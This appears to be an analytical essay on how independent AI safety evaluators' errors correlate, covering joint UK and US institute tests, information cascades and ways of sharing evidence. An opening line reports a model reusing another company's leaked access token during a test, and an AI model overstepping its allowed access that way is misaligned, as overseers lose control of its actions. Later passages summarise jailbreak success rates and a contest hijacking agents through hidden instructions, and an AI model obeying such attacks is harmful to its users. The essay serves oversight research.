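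The British incident also included a minor case of one test affecting another. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left publicly accessible on the internet, so even separate tests by a single institute weren't fully independent.

OpenAI planned to bring national institutes, evaluators and other developers together to improve testing practices, and Irregular was writing a paper on containment. Common practices would probably prevent many individual mistakes, but every tester would copy any flaws in them, so someone who didn't help write them should check them.

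### How to measure the correlation

Measuring the correlation requires knowing when each overseer was wrong and recording each overseer's answer before it sees anyone else's. Final verdicts would give too imprecise an estimate, even if someone could mark them right or wrong. If two overseers' errors on 40 models had a correlation of 0.4, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The ceiling on the effective number of votes could then be anywhere from less than 2 to 10, which is too wide a range to guide any decision.

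Smaller judgments are more promising. Several institutes could separately grade the same few hundred transcripts as harmful or harmless, and a panel of specialists could then decide the correct grades. Kohli's estimates stabilized at around 200 items. The specialists would need to read the full transcripts and preferably come from outside the institutes, or they might repeat the errors they were meant to find.

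Developers could help measure how often overseers miss the same flaws. Suppose a developer plants 60 known weaknesses in a practice model, and two teams search for them separately. One finds 20 and the other finds 15. If the teams were independent, they would find about 60 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 5 of the same weaknesses. If they find 10 of the same weaknesses instead, the correlation is about 0.41, and the two teams are equivalent to about 1.4 independent teams. The developer could also see which weaknesses both teams missed. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the developer would need to vary them.

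These measurements would be more useful if overseers recorded where their evidence came from, including the benchmark and its version, the scoring code, any contractors, the model variant and the developer documents they read before testing. Analysts could then compare pairs of overseers who share a contractor or a benchmark with pairs who don't. If pairs that shared a particular source showed a much higher correlation, that source would be the first to duplicate or replace.

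## What separate tests of the same model have found

The best public evidence on whether overseers make the same mistakes comes from the few cases where two of them tested the same model. The most detailed are from 2024, when the American and British institutes twice tested a model before its release and published their results side by side.

### The joint tests of 2024

The first model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released that December. Both times, the institutes had what they called a limited period of access and gave the developer their first findings before the release.

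US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the tests "separate but complementary". Each institute ran its own, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, so neither reached its conclusions in isolation. They divided the work like this:

| Subject | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
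| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions about laboratory work | Findings not published |
| Software and AI development | 9 public machine-learning tasks | 14 groups of tasks, over half adapted from METR's |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | Jailbreaks on a public set of harmful requests | Jailbreaks on public and private sets of harmful requests |

The American institute found that Claude, with software tools, did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests gave similar results. Yet biology is probably the area where wrongly judging a model safe would do the most harm.

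### The hacking results side by side

In each hacking task, a model had ten attempts to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated computer system, and the institutes counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The British institute also graded its tasks by the expertise they required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of security experience.

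The task counts in the last column were calculated from the published percentages. Those for o1 at non-expert level are based on the assumption that the British institute still had the 29 tasks it used for Claude.

| Test | Model under test | Best comparison model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, American | 32.5% | 35% | 13 v 14 of 40 |
| Claude, British non-expert | 90% | 82% | 26 v about 24 of 29 |
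| Claude, British apprentice | 36% | 29% | 5 v 4 of 14 |
| o1, American | 45% | 35% | 18 v 14 of 40 |
| o1, British non-expert | 79% | 90% | 23 v 26 of 29 |
| o1, British apprentice | 46% | 46% | 6 v 6 of 13 |

The new version of Claude did slightly worse than the best comparison model in the American test and slightly better in the British one, but in the American test and at the British apprentice level, the difference was a single task. US AISI and UK AISI say the American gap was smaller than the measurement error. They express this error as a standard error, which is roughly how far a score would typically move with a different set of similar tasks. It is about 7.5 percentage points for the American score and, by the same formula, about 13 points for the British apprentice score.

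The institutes tested Claude again about a month later to compare it with o1. In the American test, the new version's score rose from 13 tasks to 14 and the older version's fell from 14 to 13, which reversed their order. In the British test, the new version's score went from 5 of 14 apprentice tasks to 6 of 13. Changes to the set-up may explain part of this, but each institute's results changed by about as much as the two institutes' results had originally differed, so their apparent disagreement about Claude is most likely noise.

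The results on o1 are harder to dismiss. US AISI and UK AISI give standard errors of 8.0 and 7.6 points for the American scores, but these treat the models as if they had faced different tasks, which makes o1's ten-point lead look less remarkable than it is. On the same tasks, o1 solved every one that any comparison model solved, and three more that none of them did. It solved four more than the new Claude. If those two models were equally good and each of the four tasks had been a coin toss, one model would have won all four one time in eight. That is suggestive but not conclusive. UK AISI likewise judged o1's deficit in its own tests to be within the margin of error.

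Noise could therefore explain both results, but the institutes may also have tested different skills. The three tasks that only o1 solved in the American test were all in cryptography, which relies on abstract reasoning. Many of the British tasks involve working through a network or an operating system, which depends more on using software tools well. The early version of o1 had faults in calling tools and formatting its output. When the British institute gave models tools that might be broken, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and Claude in 72%. A model that reasons well but handles tools badly could easily lead on the American tasks and trail on the British ones.

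The faulty version of o1 could also have caused correlated errors. Both institutes changed their set-ups to work around the faults, but if the faults still affected the results, both would have underestimated what a repaired o1 could do.

One British figure is also doubtful. o1's apprentice-level score is 46% in the report's summary but 36% in the detailed results, which cover 13 tasks. The 36% figure can't be right, because solving four of 13 tasks would be 31% and solving five would be 38%. The error makes little difference to the comparison, but nobody could have spotted it without knowing the number of tasks.

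### Why agreement on safeguards was less independent than it looks

Both institutes concluded that known jailbreaks could get around Claude's safeguards. The American institute tried four attacks and graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how much they helped with a harmful request. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but with each attack at least half scored 4 or 5. The main British attack got Claude to comply with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. A separate British attack, used when Claude was acting as an agent, raised compliance from 13% to 84%.

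The two tests had a lot in common, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Both institutes took requests from the same three categories of a public collection called HarmBench. The British institute's main attack was also one of the four that the American institute used, and the British institute had modified another of the four. The institutes graded the answers more independently. The American institute used a version of Claude trained not to refuse, after adjusting its instructions to match 50 grades given by staff. The British institute used its own AI judge. For each combination of model, attack and set of requests, its staff checked at least 80 of the answers that the judge had marked as compliant, or all of them if there were few.

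The overlap only slightly weakens the conclusion, because a single working attack is enough to show that safeguards can fail. It would have mattered much more if all the attacks had failed, because two overseers who had tried many of the same attacks on the same requests would have been only slightly more reassuring than one. Agreement that a model is dangerous can therefore be convincing with less independence than agreement that it is safe.

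The choice of attack could also have changed the conclusion about whether the upgrade had made Claude safer. One public attack succeeded at the first attempt on 25% of requests with the old version and 36% with the new one. Another succeeded within 20 attempts on 53% of requests with the old version and 19% with the new one. If one overseer had tried only the first attack and another only the second, their correct measurements would have shown opposite trends.

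### What the institutes had in common

Both institutes turned the models into agents in the same way and gave them largely the same tools. Their software gave the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed a command, the software ran it in a virtual machine and returned the result, and the model continued. The American institute ran its hacking and AI-development tasks in Inspect, a testing framework from the British institute.

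For the first report, both institutes had tuned their agents mainly to Claude. An agent that suits Claude could make other models look weaker in both countries' tests. Before testing o1 on software tasks, the British institute used runs of Claude and GPT-4o to correct serious faults in its set-up. According to the report on o1, its standard errors don't account for the effect of a different agent design.

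The institutes also spent far less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, and acknowledged that more attempts or better agents might have produced higher scores. Both therefore probably underestimated the models.

The hacking tasks and the staff were more separate. The British institute wrote many of its tasks privately, partly so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, which is consistent with its having seen some of the public ones, though the institute considered the comparison very uncertain. The American hacking score was based entirely on public tasks, so the American test could not rule out that Claude had seen some of them before. The private British tasks provided a check on this.

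The institutes also had different people look at what the models did. For o1, hacking specialists from the American institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts. In the Claude test, British specialists stepped in when the model got stuck, to see how much help it needed. On one network attack, it made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out even with their help. A pass rate alone would not have distinguished this from a failure to find a correct plan.

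### Models that both countries tested in 2026

The American institute later became CAISI, and both institutes have since tested several of the same models separately. The clearest cases involve open-weight models. Anyone can download these, so overseers can test them for as long as they like without the developer's permission and be sure they are all testing the same version.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British institute also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, which CAISI (2026) had evaluated in April. Both institutes described the models' abilities by comparing them with earlier American models:

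| Model | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and to the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the best models across five subjects | About 5 months behind on short hacking tasks, and further behind on simulated networks |

The agreement on GLM-5.2 is good evidence because the tests had little in common. In the main American tests, the model had to exploit flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and solve challenges from an Arizona State University platform. The British institute used 70 of its own tasks and a set of simulated networks. But matching a model to an earlier one is a coarse measure, since only a few matches are plausible. The institutes also published a joint report on another model that July, so each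 may have known what the other had found.

The estimates of 8 months and 5 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro measure different things. The American estimate combines hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while the British one covers only hacking. The British results also vary with the type of test. The institute placed GLM-5.2 about 4 months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost 7 months behind on simulated networks, a difference about as large as the one between the two institutes' estimates for DeepSeek.

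Both institutes rated DeepSeek V4 Pro lower than its developer's own results would suggest, though the British institute tested only hacking. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's figures put the model about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made the model look worst. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

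There is less to compare for the leading American models. CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on the browser flaws and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On the university challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could easily be noise. An overseer that ran only the first test would conclude that Anthropic's model was well ahead. UK AISI wrote that the two models had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, which fits CAISI's results but is too general to show which model was better.

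For GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI's results on hacking and SecureBio's on biology can't confirm or contradict each other, because they cover different risks.

### Joint reports since 2024

CAISI has often published alone, for example on DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, but it still publishes joint reports with UK AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covered another Chinese model in July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released it.

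The institutes found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32% on the browser flaws, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

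Unlike the 2024 reports, the joint report presents a single set of results without saying which institute produced them. That gives officials a clearer message, but readers can't tell whether two teams reached the same answer. For example, GLM-5.2 scores 24% on the browser flaws in the joint report and 21.4% (standard error 0.9) in CAISI's own report. The gap could come from chance or a small difference in set-up. If the joint report named the team behind each score, readers could at least ask whether two teams had run the test differently.

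The American centre still reported on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the June restriction on publishing that Transformer describes, so other overseers had some new American findings to use. Both models are Chinese, and the restriction may have applied only to American ones.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The 2024 reports can't settle why the institutes got different results on o1, because each ran only its own hacking tasks. The table shows o1's lead over the new Claude in percentage points, using the British non-expert tasks:

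| | American tasks | British tasks |
|---|---|---|
| American team | +10 | Not run |
| British team | Not run | −11 |

Having each team also run the other's tasks would show where the difference came from. If both teams found o1 ahead on the American tasks and behind on the British ones, the tasks would explain the difference. If the American team found o1 ahead on both sets and the British team found it behind on both, the cause would be how the teams ran their tests. Running each of the four combinations of team and task set twice would show how much of the difference was noise.

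The sets of tasks would need to be larger. If two models get different results on one task in five, a team needs about 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-percentage-point lead. Both teams should also record their results before seeing each other's. The 2024 reports don't mention them doing this.

This would show whether the teams differ, but not whether they make the same mistakes. To measure that, a third team could spend much longer on each task to find out what the model can really do, and the institutes could count how often each had missed something.

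Suppose there are 600 cases in which a model can solve a task, perhaps from running about 100 tasks on each of several open-weight models. In a random half of the cases, both teams use the same agent design, and in the other half each builds its own. Each team misses 60 of the 300 cases in each half. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 12 of the same cases in each half (300 × 0.2 × 0.2). The results might be:

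| | Cases both teams miss | Correlation | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent design | 36 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Separate agent designs | 21 | 0.19 | 1.7 |

Random assignment would spread the hard tasks about evenly between the two halves. The drop from 36 to 21 would therefore be evidence that the shared agent design caused some of the misses the teams had in common. The remaining nine or so above the expected 12 could come from tasks that are hard for any team, or from something else the teams still shared. The institutes could repeat the experiment with other things they share, such as prompts or AI judges.

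The main obstacle is that the British institute would have to show its private tasks to another team, which increases the risk that the tasks leak into a model's training data. The institute could write a separate set for the experiment, or let the American team run the tasks on British computers.

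## Sharing raw results or sharing conclusions

An institute takes a risk when it shows its private tasks to another team, so it matters how much overseers gain by sharing raw results instead of just conclusions. In a simple example, three overseers test a model that is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Two get weakly reassuring results, each 1.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and judge the model safe. The third gets a result 10 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, and judges it unsafe. The majority verdict is "safe".

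An official who knows how strong each result is would reach the opposite conclusion. The two reassuring results together favour safety by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, while the worrying one favours danger by 10 to 1. The odds that the model is unsafe are therefore 10/2.25, or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 82%. If both reassuring results came from the same test, the official should count them only once, which raises the odds to 10/1.5, or about 6.7 to 1, and the probability to 87%.

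| What the official knows | What the official concludes |
|---|---|
| Three verdicts | Safe, by two votes to one |
| Each overseer's probability that the model is unsafe (40%, 40% and 91%), averaged | 57% likely to be unsafe |
| The same probabilities, combined as independent evidence | 82% likely to be unsafe |
| The same probabilities, and that two came from one test | 87% likely to be unsafe |

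Averaging the probabilities gives too low a figure because two weak results dilute a strong one. Giving more weight to the most competent overseer's vote wouldn't reliably fix this, because that weight reflects how often the overseer is right, and even a mediocre overseer sometimes finds something decisive.

In this example, the official needs only a probability from each overseer and a note of where it came from, not transcripts. Raw results become necessary when someone has made a mistake, as in the 2024 pilot, where shared logs exposed a scoring error. If the worrying result here were also a scoring error, the probability that the model is unsafe would fall from 87% to 40%.

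### Exchanging probabilities until everyone agrees

Perhaps overseers could avoid sharing raw results by repeatedly exchanging and revising their probabilities. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same beliefs must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely.

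Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how people could reach that point. One person states a probability. The listener rules out every situation in which the speaker would have stated a different one, then replies with a revised probability, which lets the first person rule out more situations. If there are only finitely many situations to consider, the revisions must eventually stop.

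When the exchange stops, the first person would state the same probability, b, in every situation that the two people's statements haven't ruled out. These situations fall into groups, one for each thing that person might have seen. The probability is b within each group, so it is also b across all of them. By the same reasoning, the second person's probability, c, is the probability across the same situations. Since the two started with the same beliefs, b and c must be equal.

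Overseers who share only their conclusions can still agree on a different probability from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* shows this with coin flips, and the same arithmetic works for tests. Two overseers each pick one of two tests at random and run it, and neither knows which test the other ran. Each test is right 90% of the time. Both overseers get "safe", so each thinks the model is 90% likely to be safe.

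One of them says "90%". The other thinks it equally likely that they ran the same test or different ones. Two "safe" results then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855 if the model is safe, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055 if it is unsafe. That makes the model about 94% likely to be safe, and the first overseer can now work out the same figure. But the full evidence would have given either 90%, if they had run the same test, or 99%, if they had run different ones. An official who needs odds of 10 to 1 would release the model at 94%, even though the odds are only 9 to 1 if both overseers ran the same test.

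Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, because an exact probability usually reveals the evidence behind it. If one test were right 90% of the time and the other 91%, each overseer's first figure would show which test it had run. But real overseers round their figures or write "low risk", which hides these small differences. They also start with different beliefs about how dangerous models are, and few could work out what evidence led another institute to say 91%. The LessWrong reviewer similarly concludes that people usually have to share their actual observations to make progress.

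Early agreement can also mislead. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes two perfectly rational people who take turns stating a probability. The first four statements are all 25%, but each repetition rules out some possibilities, and then both people say 75%, which is what their combined evidence supported from the start. If two overseers compared figures once and stopped because they matched, they could miss a danger that their combined evidence would have revealed.

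### Discussing what everyone already knows

People often don't share all their evidence, even when they are free to. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. They all know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. Each sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three would vote "guilty", and weighting their votes by confidence wouldn't change the verdict. But together they have three reasons to acquit and two to convict. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can find the best answer from their own information alone.

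In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students read about three invented candidates for student president and then choose one together. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each, along with some neutral points. In some groups, every student read everything. In the rest, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student, so the group still had all eight between them. The researchers also hid some of B's and C's bad points from each student. In some of these groups, B looked best to everyone, while in others B looked best to half the students and C to the other half.

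| Information | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Split, so that B looked best | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Split, so that B or C looked best | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Support for A fell slightly after discussion in the groups with split information, although discussion should have helped these groups most. Afterwards, these students remembered more good points about the winner than before, though most had already read those points. The researchers had expected groups that began divided between B and C to explore the evidence more thoroughly, but found no sign of this. The seven split-information groups that chose A each had at least two members who preferred A before the discussion.

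Later research suggests this wasn't a chance result. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on what they all knew, but they didn't reliably bring out more of what only one member knew. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They too mostly discussed what they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

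Overseers have some advantages over these students, who had to hand back the candidates' descriptions before the discussion and rely on memory. An institute can send its report to the others and give them a week to read it. A was "best" only in that other students had rated more of A's attributes as desirable, whereas a working attack on a model's safeguards is much harder to ignore. But the same problem could easily arise when ten institutes that have all run the same public benchmark meet, because the benchmark is the one thing they can all discuss. Each overseer could start by listing the findings that only it has.

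### Counting the same evidence twice

Sharing evidence can also mislead people who don't notice that several reports have a common source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number using signals from four computers. Some participants saw all four signals. Others saw computer A's signal and three reports, each averaging A's signal with that of one other computer.

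The right estimate in both cases is the average of the four original signals. Suppose these are 60, 30, 30 and 30, which average 37.5. Someone in the second group would see 60, 45, 45 and 45. They could easily recover the originals, because each 45 is the average of 60 and another signal, which must be 30. But many participants took the reports at face value, and averaging them here would give about 49. Most of these participants could do the arithmetic but didn't think about the overlap, and their estimates improved a lot when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying signals.

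*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a similar error in group discussions, where people repeat the arguments they have in common and fail to allow for the repetition. An official who reads four safety reports could make the same mistake if three of them rely partly on one contractor's tests. The participants in the experiment knew exactly how the computers had produced each report, but officials often won't know how safety reports were produced. Overseers would therefore have to list their sources, and someone would have to point out the overlaps.

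### Seeing other people's estimates

A third group of experiments tested whether seeing each other's estimates makes a group less accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer factual questions, each five times. Between answers, some students saw their group's average estimate, some saw all the individual estimates, and others saw neither. The students who saw this information gave estimates that moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate got no more accurate.

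This result is less damning than it sounds, because the diversity prediction theorem implies that if the average stays the same and the estimates move closer together, the individual estimates have become more accurate on average. The convergence mostly misleads people who use the spread of estimates to judge how uncertain the group is. Suppose overseers first estimate a model's success rate at 30%, 45% and 60%. An official can see that the rate is very uncertain. If the overseers then see each other's estimates and revise them to 43%, 45% and 47%, the official will probably trust the figure more, even though the overseers have no new evidence for it.

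In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) placed people in online networks of 40 and let them revise their estimates after seeing those of their contacts. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because people who started closer to the truth tended to change their answers less. When everyone instead saw the same central person's estimate, the group moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

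An invented example shows both effects. Three overseers estimate 42, 60 and 60 when the true figure is 40, so their average is 54. If the accurate overseer keeps its estimate and the other two move halfway to the average, the new average is 52. If the accurate overseer instead moves halfway towards a respected colleague at 60, and the other two keep their estimates, the average rises to 57.

So who gives way probably matters more than whether overseers see each other's estimates. People answering simple factual questions may have some sense of how much they know, but overseers rarely learn whether they were right, so the ones who hold firm could just be the most senior or the most stubborn. If everyone looks to the British or American institute, the network would also resemble Becker's centralised groups more than the equal ones. Asking overseers to record their own estimates before they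 see anyone else's would at least preserve the original spread, and formal procedures such as Delphi build on this.

### What overseers can share, and what stops them

Overseers can share different amounts of detail, and the most useful material is usually the hardest to share:

| What an overseer shares | What it allows others to do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Count it as a vote | Many overseers avoid giving verdicts |
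| Score or probability | Judge how strong the evidence is | The result may be classified |
| Sources and settings | Notice when two results rely on the same evidence | Contracts may hide who did the testing |
| Transcripts | Find errors in scoring or set-up | They may contain dangerous instructions or developer secrets |
| Tasks | Rerun the test | They may leak into training data |

Classification limits which overseers can see each other's results, depending on their nationality and security clearance. American agencies can probably pool classified results through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that Edwards (2026) describes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Pooling them with Britain's institute would probably be harder, and with a nonprofit much harder.

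Leaked tasks can cause errors in either direction. A model that has seen the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge may look more dangerous than it is, while a model whose developer trained it to refuse the exact requests in a safeguards test may look safer than it is. Every overseer that uses the leaked test will make the same mistake, so sharing tasks widely could cause the correlated errors that overseers are trying to avoid by sharing their work.

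Developers have secrets to protect too, such as the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods for outside testing don't protect both sides well enough, and that evaluators' secrets are less protected than developers'. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet normally sends every question to the developer's computers and has to trust the developer not to look.

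### The hijacking contest

One project shows that overseers can learn things from raw data that they could not learn from any collection of verdicts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public contest to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails or websites. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. The American centre CAISI analysed the results with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers, and describes this work in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

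At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, so a list of verdicts would have marked them all "vulnerable". The results of individual attempts show that the success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least, and that more capable models weren't consistently safer.

After the contest, the researchers tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Some kinds of attack worked on many models and in many situations, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The researchers could find this pattern only because they had the attacks themselves, not just the success rates. If overseers divide models among themselves, an attack that one team finds on a well-defended model is therefore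 worth trying on all the others.

The organisers also sensibly limited access to the attacks, giving each developer those on its own models and giving the full set only to the American and British institutes. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its security tests. If UK AISI does the same, both institutes' future tests will rely partly on the same attacks, and a model trained to resist them could look safe to both. Each institute would benefit from keeping some attacks of its own that the other has never seen.

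### Testing a model without seeing it

In March 2026, CAISI announced an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without revealing it (CAISI, 2026). They plan to research ways to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security.

OpenMined had already tried this with UK AISI staff and Anthropic in 2024. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes running the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the computer's operator. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public set of biology questions, so the trial did not protect anything that was actually secret.

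In an August 2026 pilot, Singapore's institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it on unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Each side submitted its material and approved the code, which then ran in the enclave. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google already kept outside prompts confidential through contracts and a policy of not recording them. With the enclave, evaluators no longer have to trust the company to follow through on those commitments.

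The pilot used one of Google's smaller models, and the companies and nonprofits that reported its success had all helped run it. But the method could be useful between overseers as well as between an overseer and a developer. For instance, the American institute could run Britain's private hacking tasks with its own agent software without anyone in Washington reading them. This would remove the main obstacle to having each team run the other's tests.

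An enclave can't replace reading the transcripts, though. If the American team received only a score of 45%, it couldn't tell whether the model had failed the other tasks or the scoring program had missed some correct answers. The British team could read the answers, but it might have written the faulty scoring program. The two institutes could compromise by letting a few cleared specialists from each side read a random sample of transcripts together. Overseers could more easily check whether they share sources, by exchanging digital fingerprints of their test questions. The fingerprints match if two questions are identical, but they don't reveal the questions. This check would miss reworded copies.

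### How much detail is enough

An experiment with practice cases could show how much overseers lose by withholding raw results. Each case would consist of three test reports on a model whose dangerous abilities the organisers had already established. Panels of experienced evaluators would decide whether each model was safe to release. The organisers would randomly give some panels only the three verdicts, others probabilities and a list of sources, and the rest the full logs as well. All panels would have the same amount of time, so reading logs would leave less time for other work, as in a real review.

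The organisers would plant a different problem in each group of cases. In one group, two reports would come from the same test. In another, one report would contain a scoring error. In a third, each report would contain a different part of the evidence for a hidden danger. The experiment would need about 250 decisions for each level of sharing to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 85% correct. It would need more if the same few panels made all the decisions.

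If panels given only probabilities and sources did almost as well as those given full logs, overseers could keep most of their secret material to themselves. I expect those panels to handle duplicated tests well but to miss most of the scoring errors.

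## Whether overseers should judge in sequence or at the same time

Overseers rarely finish testing an AI model on the same day. One may get access first or run a quicker test, and the others may hear its verdict while they are still working. If they hear the verdict without the evidence, they can all respond sensibly and still make the group less accurate.

Judging in sequence risks an information cascade, in which later judges rationally ignore their own evidence because earlier verdicts outweigh it. Two papers described the idea in 1992: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The judges in both papers care only about being right, so a cascade doesn't require a fear of standing out, though that fear can lead to similar behaviour.

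### How a cascade starts

In the simplest version, an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Overseers judge it one after another. Each runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. It then gives the verdict that is more likely to be correct, or tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

The first overseer has only its own test to go on, so its verdict reveals the test's result. If it clears the model and the second overseer's test is also reassuring, the second clears the model too. If the second overseer's test is worrying, the two results cancel out and the second overseer tosses a coin.

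Now suppose the third overseer sees two clearances. The first test must have been reassuring. The second was either reassuring, or worrying and followed by a lucky coin toss. So the second clearance had a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the model is safe, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is unsafe. The two clearances together give these odds that the model is safe:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.85 / 0.65) = about 3.05 to 1

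If the third overseer's own test gives a worrying result, the overseer divides these odds by 0.7/0.3, which leaves odds of 1.3 to 1 that the model is safe. Those odds still favor safety, so the overseer clears the model despite the test result.

The third overseer would have cleared the model whatever its own evidence showed, so the fourth learns nothing from its verdict. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later overseer. After the first two clearances the model is about 75% likely to be safe, and even a hundred clearances in a row would not raise that probability.

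If the model is in fact unsafe, the first two verdicts can turn out in three ways:

| First two verdicts | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both "unsafe" | 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Everyone objects, correctly |
| Both "safe" | 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Everyone clears it, wrongly |
| One of each | 21% | The third overseer starts afresh |

If the first two overseers split, their tests disagreed and so cancel out, which puts the third overseer in the first one's position. The sequence eventually ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. Only about 4% of sequences are still undecided after four overseers.

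### Sealed verdicts

The alternative is for each overseer to seal its verdict, by recording it before seeing anyone else's. The table shows how often the majority is wrong under each arrangement:

| Number of overseers | Sealed verdicts | Verdicts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 24.9% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 24.7% |

From the third overseer onwards, looking at earlier verdicts raises each overseer's accuracy from 70% to about 75%. But the group loses the information in the tests that these overseers ignore. Five sealed verdicts taken together are more accurate than any number given in sequence.

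The loss is greater if any overseer's objection can stop a release. With three sealed verdicts, an unsafe model gets through only if all three tests miss the danger, which happens 2.7% of the time. When the overseers judge in sequence, it gets through 19.5% of the time if each still tries only to be right, because after two clearances the third overseer clears the model whatever its own test shows. Judging in sequence does stop fewer safe models, 40.5% instead of 65.7%. But a country that gave several bodies a veto to catch rare dangers would lose much of the benefit by letting them hear each other's verdicts first.

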